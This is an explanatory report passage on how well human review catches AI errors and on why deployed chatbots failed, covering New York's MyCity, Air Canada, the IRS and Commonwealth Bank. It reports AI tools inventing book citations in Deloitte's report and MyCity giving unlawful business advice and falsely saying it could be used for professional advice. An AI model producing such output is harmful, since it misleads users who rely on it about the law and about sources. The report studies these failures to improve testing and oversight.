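In hiring, a reviewer can go wrong even when no single decision looks like a mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified.

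The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. They based the moderate level of bias on tests of three real language models, and set the severe level so that the AI recommended only one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring white applicants | Chance that a participant chose more white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
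| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favored white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favored white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favored other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favored other applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them. Taking a test of unconscious bias first seemed to shift choices by about 13 percentage points toward applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

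Participants came from an online research panel and weren't professional recruiters, though their choices didn't vary significantly with their hiring experience. They also had little reason to disagree with the AI, because following its recommendation is a reasonable way to choose among four equally good applicants. The bias becomes visible only across many decisions, so a recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time might never see it. The experiment therefore shows that review by individuals is a poor safeguard against bias between similar applicants, but it doesn't show that people would follow the AI in choosing a clearly worse one.

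### What Deloitte's review consisted of

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine a welfare compliance system for about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Near the end of the work, Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.

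In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that every team member had received training on the importance of comparing AI output with source materials, and that the team reviewed the output before using it. Deloitte wrote that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". It did not say who did the checking or how many citations they looked up.

The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited two books that their supposed author said did not exist. One of them appeared on five pages. A welfare academic noticed the problems and told a journalist, whose questions appear in correspondence released by DEWR (Rishniw (2025)). Anyone could have found the mistakes by searching for the titles. The team had given the AI its complete source list and asked it to tidy the citations, so reviewers may have looked for formatting errors rather than invented books.

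In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The case is therefore weak evidence about how many errors a careful review misses, but better evidence that training and a written policy don't guarantee a careful review. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, similarly points out that review works only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens.

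DEWR's own checks couldn't easily make up for this. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyze computer code, but Deloitte hadn't told it that AI was also used for citations, which broke the firm's own policy. A second review under Deloitte's chief risk officer led to corrections to the citations and the court summary. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. DEWR demanded back the last A$97,587.11 of the fee and later confirmed a refund.

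### Remedies for weak review

The confirmation step that Ontario's scribes lacked would make responsibility clear, but a hurried clinician can tick a box without reading the draft. A more specific prompt would probably work better. Before showing the draft, the software could ask which allergies and medicines came up in the visit, so that the clinician has a list to check it against. Fox and colleagues found that a similar change helps AI reviewers, but a hospital would have to test whether it helps people.

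An AI scribe can make a note easier to check by linking each sentence to the matching part of the recording. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so links should reduce this deference. Explanations written by the AI don't consistently reduce it, and they sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Links do little to reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link, but the software could highlight parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use.

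**Planted test errors.** An organization can measure the share of errors reviewers catch by adding drafts with known errors to their work, as long as it removes those drafts before anyone relies on them. This may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%, so the hospital would have roughly 100 to 200 serious errors remaining rather than exactly 150.

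Planted errors have to resemble the system's own, since obvious ones would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Omissions are hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove a fact completely from a note, and 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

If a second clinician also catches 70% of errors, independently of the first, the hospital's 150 remaining errors fall to 45. But the two may overlook the same errors. If the second catches only 30% of those the first missed, 105 remain. The extra reading could also use up all the time the scribe saved.

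An AI second reader is cheaper than a human one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and these could make the combined list too long to be useful.

Most of the AI reviewers that Fox and colleagues tested were close to guessing at whether a note was missing a fact. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. If 150 of the 10,000 notes still lacked an important fact after a clinician's review, this version would flag about 55 of them, along with about 611 complete notes. Clinicians would have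 to recheck about 12 notes for each omission they found. That could be worthwhile for catching missing allergies, but probably not for minor details, and the rates could be quite different on another hospital's notes.

### Testing the reviewer and the system together

A system's error rate and a reviewer's general competence don't show how well the system and reviewer will work together. Reviewers may become careless with a good model, or may immediately spot the errors a mediocre one makes. The organization should therefore measure the quality of the output after review.

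In this invented example, the benefits agency wants caseworkers to send replies drafted by its assistant. It takes 600 real questions and randomly divides its caseworkers into two groups. One group answers the questions without the assistant, and the other checks the assistant's drafts. Both work at their normal pace with their normal reference materials. Experts then grade the drafts and both sets of replies without knowing which is which.

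| | Replies with a serious error | Caseworker's minutes per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 48 (8%) | 8 |
| Drafts before review | 36 (6%) | – |
| Drafts after review | 24 (4%) | 5 |

With the assistant, caseworkers make half as many serious errors and save three minutes on each reply. The agency should also compare each draft with the reply sent. It might find that caseworkers corrected 16 of the 36 faulty drafts but introduced errors into four good ones. They would then have caught 44% of the faulty drafts, and changes to the instructions or the screen might raise that share. If they had corrected six and introduced errors into ten, the replies would have been worse than the drafts.

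The test should include at least a few dozen caseworkers, because results from two or three would mostly reflect those individuals. If the assistant makes very few serious errors, 600 drafts won't contain enough of them to measure the share that caseworkers catch, and the agency will have to plant some. The agency should report the planted errors separately so that they don't inflate the system's error rate.

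To detect the effect that Wilson and colleagues found, an employer could hide the AI's recommendations from recruiters for a random half of its vacancies, then compare which groups of applicants get interviews in each half. Checking decisions one at a time would miss the effect.

The acceptance threshold should apply to the replies caseworkers send. The agency should also repeat a smaller version of the test after a few months, when caseworkers have got used to the assistant and may be reading its drafts less closely.

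## Why did deployed systems fail, and could testing have caught it?

Some organizations learned about their systems' errors only after release, from reporters, auditors, a customer or a union. Four well-documented cases are New York City's chatbot for businesses, Air Canada's website chatbot, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chat service and an Australian bank's voice bot. A few days of simple testing would probably have revealed each chatbot's main problem. The bank made a mistaken forecast, which takes longer to check. But finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. New York kept its chatbot online for about 22 months after reporters showed that it was giving unlawful advice.

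Air Canada's and the IRS's chatbots did not use language models, but their cases are useful because a language model doing either job would have to meet the same requirements.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation launched the MyCity chatbot in fall 2023 to answer questions about running a business in the city. It used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. Its job was similar to the claimant assistant's, since users wanted current local rules they could act on.

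It isn't clear what the city tested beforehand. The office later gave auditors a one-page summary of tests from 2023, which was too brief to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the chatbot, recalled that officials always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot basic questions in March 2024, it answered that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. All of this is illegal in the city, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. When the Associated Press tried the chatbot the following week, its answers allowed an employer to fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant to serve cheese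 that a rat had bitten (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, 2024).

These answers show that the chatbot failed to meet the job's most basic requirement, accuracy on current local rules. They don't show how often it was wrong, because reporters may choose questions they expect to cause trouble. City staff could have run the simplest test in a day by asking the city's inspectors for 30 rules that businesses often break, then asking the chatbot about each one. If it got 10% of such questions wrong, 30 questions would have had a 96% chance of revealing at least one error.

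### The pilot defence

The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said the team would fix the problems and that letting users find them was normal: "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." A spokesperson told Engadget the chatbot was a "clearly marked pilot beta product" and that the site encouraged users to double-check the answers.

This defence has some merit. Real users ask things that testers don't think of, and GOV.UK Chat's builders also ran public pilots. But the city didn't need the public to check whether the chatbot got the rule on tips right, because city staff knew the rule and could have asked it themselves.

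The disclaimer also left users to check the answers, though they had come to the chatbot because they didn't know the rules. After the first reports, the city strengthened the disclaimer to tell users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

### What the Comptroller found

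Although the chatbot was still in beta, the city expanded it in March 2025 to cover content from 311, the city's general information service. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined the chatbot as part of a wider review, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025), published that December. The auditors read the office's own reports on the chatbot for July and August 2025 and asked the chatbot questions themselves, including some that the press had reported it answering incorrectly.

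The office had analyzed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. The auditors then asked the same question about restaurant trash twice. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered in detail about a "5 year old kid". Such sensitivity to wording could especially affect people who are still learning English.

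The audit doesn't explain how the office chose the 48 questions, and the auditors caution that their results can't be projected to all answers. The audit is therefore good evidence that the chatbot was inconsistent, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate. The office and the Comptroller also disagreed about how to calculate two of the main figures.

| Measure | Office | Comptroller | Reason for the difference |
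|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | The office divided by a smaller count of questions |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The office divided by all responses, the Comptroller by the 70 ratings |

Both feedback figures seem to come from the same 50 complaints, since users asked a little over 2,200 questions in the two months. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. The Comptroller's figure includes only users who gave a rating, and they may have been more dissatisfied than most. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because a shopkeeper who believed a wrong answer about tips would have had no reason to complain.

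The Comptroller's accuracy figures are more useful, but they still seem to rely on the office's judgment of which answers were right. The office's August report recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors easily found some. Independent experts could have measured the system's accuracy by grading a random sample of a few hundred answers.

The city's earlier repairs may be why the chatbot left some questions unanswered. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that after the 2024 investigation the city improved some answers but appeared to limit what the chatbot would respond to. A retest using only the reporters' questions might have shown improvement even though users with ordinary questions about business licenses got no answer.

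The Comptroller recommended structured testing of the chatbot for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The office disagreed, saying it already did such testing and that accuracy was 95% to 99%. The office also had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta.

In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible budget cut. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports and told him about the chatbot. A spokesperson confirmed that the city planned to take it down but had not set a date, and it was offline by February 4. The reporters' tests therefore contributed to the decision, but only after an election and a budget shortfall.

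### Air Canada's refund advice

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to said they could not. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and was refused.

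In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. New York asked users to do much the same in its disclaimer, though a court might treat an explicit warning differently.

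The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure a statement was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that statement. It did not find that the chatbot had made a binding contract, but the result for the airline was much the same as if the chatbot had been authorized to offer the discount. A company may have to pay when a customer believes what its chatbot tells them, even if the company gave the chatbot no authority to change a refund policy.

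The ruling mentions no tests before launch. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot dated from before generative AI was available, so its answers were probably scripted. If so, the easiest test would have been to have someone compare each answer with the page it linked to. At three minutes each, checking 200 answers would take about ten hours.

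A company can't list every answer a language model might give, but it could ask the model about each refund, discount and deadline in several ways and compare the replies with its policies. For the most expensive promises, the software could display the policy's exact wording.

In February 2023, Air Canada admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. It offered a C$200 coupon and then contested the claim.

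### The IRS's chatbot and typed questions

The IRS launched a chatbot in December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return, partly to reduce calls to its phone line. Users can choose from menus or type a word or question. The chatbot gives preprogrammed responses and does not use generative AI, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

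In March 2025 the auditors tried both ways of using the chatbot.

| What the auditors tried | Number tested | Faulty or insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Paths through the menus | 206 | 29 (14%) |
| Typed words and questions | 53 | 44 (83%) |

In an audit, the IRS's chatbot failed on 83% of 53 typed terms. It didn't recognize "Debit Card", for example, and it answered some other terms with computer code. A team that tested only the menus would have concluded that the chatbot mostly worked. The audit doesn't describe the IRS's tests before launch, so it isn't clear whether the IRS tested only the menus. It also doesn't say whether taxpayers commonly use the 53 terms, so the failure rate for the questions they type could be higher or lower than 83%.

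The chatbot needed to understand users' own words but didn't. The easiest test would have been to type in 50 phrases from recent calls. Some participants in the Oxford experiment on medical advice had a related difficulty describing a problem to a model.

The IRS had little chance of noticing the problem after launch because it had no performance measures for its chat services. The chatbot asked users whether its information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Statistics on the live chat with staff were so unreliable that they showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed three. The IRS still made live chat permanent in June 2025. The auditors also found that the agency could not substantiate an internal document's claim linking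 a fall in phone calls to the chatbots.

In this case, testing changed a deployed system. The auditors reported the faults to the IRS in June 2025, and the agency says it has since corrected the broken links and insufficient responses. It agreed to all nine of the audit's recommendations and also asked its supplier to let people type questions in the Spanish version, as they already could in the English one.

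Some cities have avoided language models so that their chatbots can't invent rules. Ted Ross, Los Angeles's chief information officer, told the Associated Press that the city closely curated the content its chatbots used and did not rely on language models. This approach probably prevents answers like the one about the rat-bitten cheese. But a scripted chatbot can still fail to understand its users, as the IRS's did, or contain the wrong policy, as Air Canada's did.

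Replacing a faulty chatbot with staff doesn't guarantee correct answers either. In a separate TIGTA audit, *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), inspectors posed as taxpayers at IRS walk-in offices. They made 91 surprise visits and used only three questions (CPA Practice Advisor, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). Staff gave incorrect tax law advice in nearly half of the visits, according to Cohn's *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers* (2026). One question was about recovering a share of a joint refund that had gone toward a spouse's old tax debt, and staff got it wrong 20 times. Such questions may be harder than most of those the chatbot receives, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable.

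### Commonwealth Bank's staffing forecast

Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot in June 2025 to find out why customers were calling and send them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. iTnews didn't say whether the bot used a language model. In late July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs. ITPro reported that the bank attributed a fall of 2,000 calls a week to the bot.

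The staff's union disputed this. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN: CBA backflips on customer service job cuts*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months.

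The voice bot may have sorted calls well, but Commonwealth Bank wrongly assumed that it could do without 45 people, and an accuracy test would not have revealed that mistake. The bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes tools that help its developers evaluate the quality, robustness and fairness of generative AI. These checks are sensible, but they don't show how many calls staff will have to answer.

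Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts about the forecast. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week are about 333 hours of work, or roughly nine full-time jobs. The calls would have occupied 45 full-time staff only if each took about 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting some of the jobs. One belonged to Kathryn Sullivan, who had been writing scripts and testing responses for a chatbot, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*.

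The fall was also small compared with the bank's total calls. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) puts the total at about 50,000 a day, so a fall of 2,000 a week would be under 1% of calls. Ordinary variation could easily produce or hide a change of that size.

The easiest check would have been to look at overtime, since a call center whose staff are working extra hours probably can't spare 45 employees. A better check would have been to let a random 10% of callers bypass the bot for several months and compare how much staff time each group needed. This would have separated the bot's effect from other changes in demand. The bank would have had to keep paying the 45 staff during the test, but it could have avoided distressing them and having to apologize publicly.

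The bank has since introduced a larger customer service platform after testing it on banking cases. The bank says the platform resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 without customers leaving the messaging service. To use that figure for a staffing decision, the bank would also need to know how many of those customers later phoned about the same problem.

### Why the faults reached the public

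These cases, together with some discussed earlier, suggest five causes. More testing would have addressed only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would more testing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The organization tested the wrong thing | Commonwealth Bank relied on a short-term fall in calls | Yes, if it had measured the need for staff |
| It tested too few cases | Ontario judged AI scribes on two recordings | Yes |
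| It accepted known faults | New York kept MyCity online after the 2024 reports | Not by itself |
| Use spread beyond the approved job | Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote clinical notes with VA GPT | Only if someone had noticed the new use |
| Nobody had the task of stopping it | MyCity stayed in beta with no end date | Not by itself |

Some failures had more than one cause. Ontario tested AI scribes on too few cases and approved some that had failed on those cases. New York accepted known faults in its chatbot and then expanded what the chatbot was used for. Deloitte's report with invented citations doesn't fit the table well, because the firm required a check but its staff didn't do it properly. Air Canada's failure is hard to classify without knowing what the airline tested.

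A city might reasonably keep a chatbot online while fixing a minor fault, such as sometimes getting a museum's opening hours wrong. Unlawful advice about wages and housing is much more serious, and the city could have blocked those topics immediately and referred users to staff. The audit does not describe an error rate at which the office would have withdrawn the chatbot.

The labels "pilot" and "beta" made it easier to postpone such decisions. The IRS ran live chat as a pilot for more than seven years, and managers said they had not formally assessed how well staff handled the chats because it was a pilot. New York's beta lasted more than two years. A pilot is supposed to end in a decision, so an organization should set an end date and an acceptance threshold before the pilot starts. It should also name someone who can suspend the system. For example, the benefits agency could grade 300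 answers a month and require that person to suspend the assistant if more than two contain severe errors.

### Why reported failures are weak evidence about all systems

These four cases became public because someone was able and willing to expose them. The auditors could demand records from New York and the IRS, but private companies rarely face that kind of scrutiny. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and a customer without one might have had no case. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, asked in National Magazine whether Air Canada would have been better off settling. When a company settles such a dispute privately, the failure may never become public.

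Successes are less likely than failures to make the news, so we can't tell from reported cases what share of systems fail. Suppose the press has reported 25 failures, half of all that occurred. Those 50 failures could be 5% of 1,000 deployed systems or 50% of 100.

Counting articles or database entries doesn't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on MyCity that includes Quartz's *New York City's AI chatbot is telling people to break laws* (2024). That article retells The Markup's findings, so it isn't independent evidence. The press also labels some ordinary software as AI. The Hill called Air Canada's system an "AI chatbot", and Accounting Today filed Cohn's *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (2026) under "Artificial Intelligence". A count of language-model failures based on news coverage could wrongly include both.

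Studying only failures also can't show that poor testing caused them. Many successful chatbots may have had equally little testing but easier jobs or better documents. To find out, researchers would need to compare how a representative group of systems was tested, including ones that worked well and ones that organizations dropped before launch. Organizations have little reason to announce that they dropped a system, so researchers may have the most trouble finding the cases in which testing worked best.

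Hindsight also makes the right test look more obvious than it was, because it is easy to propose a question about bereavement fares after reading the Air Canada ruling. A fairer standard is whether someone who knew only the job would have included the test. By that standard, New York should have asked about tips and wages, and the IRS should have typed in common phrases. Air Canada's error would have been easier to miss. If it was the only fault among 200 answers, a tester who checked 30 at random would have had a 15% chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, the airline would have needed to check every answer about refunds. That is reasonable for a short script but impossible for everything a language model might write.
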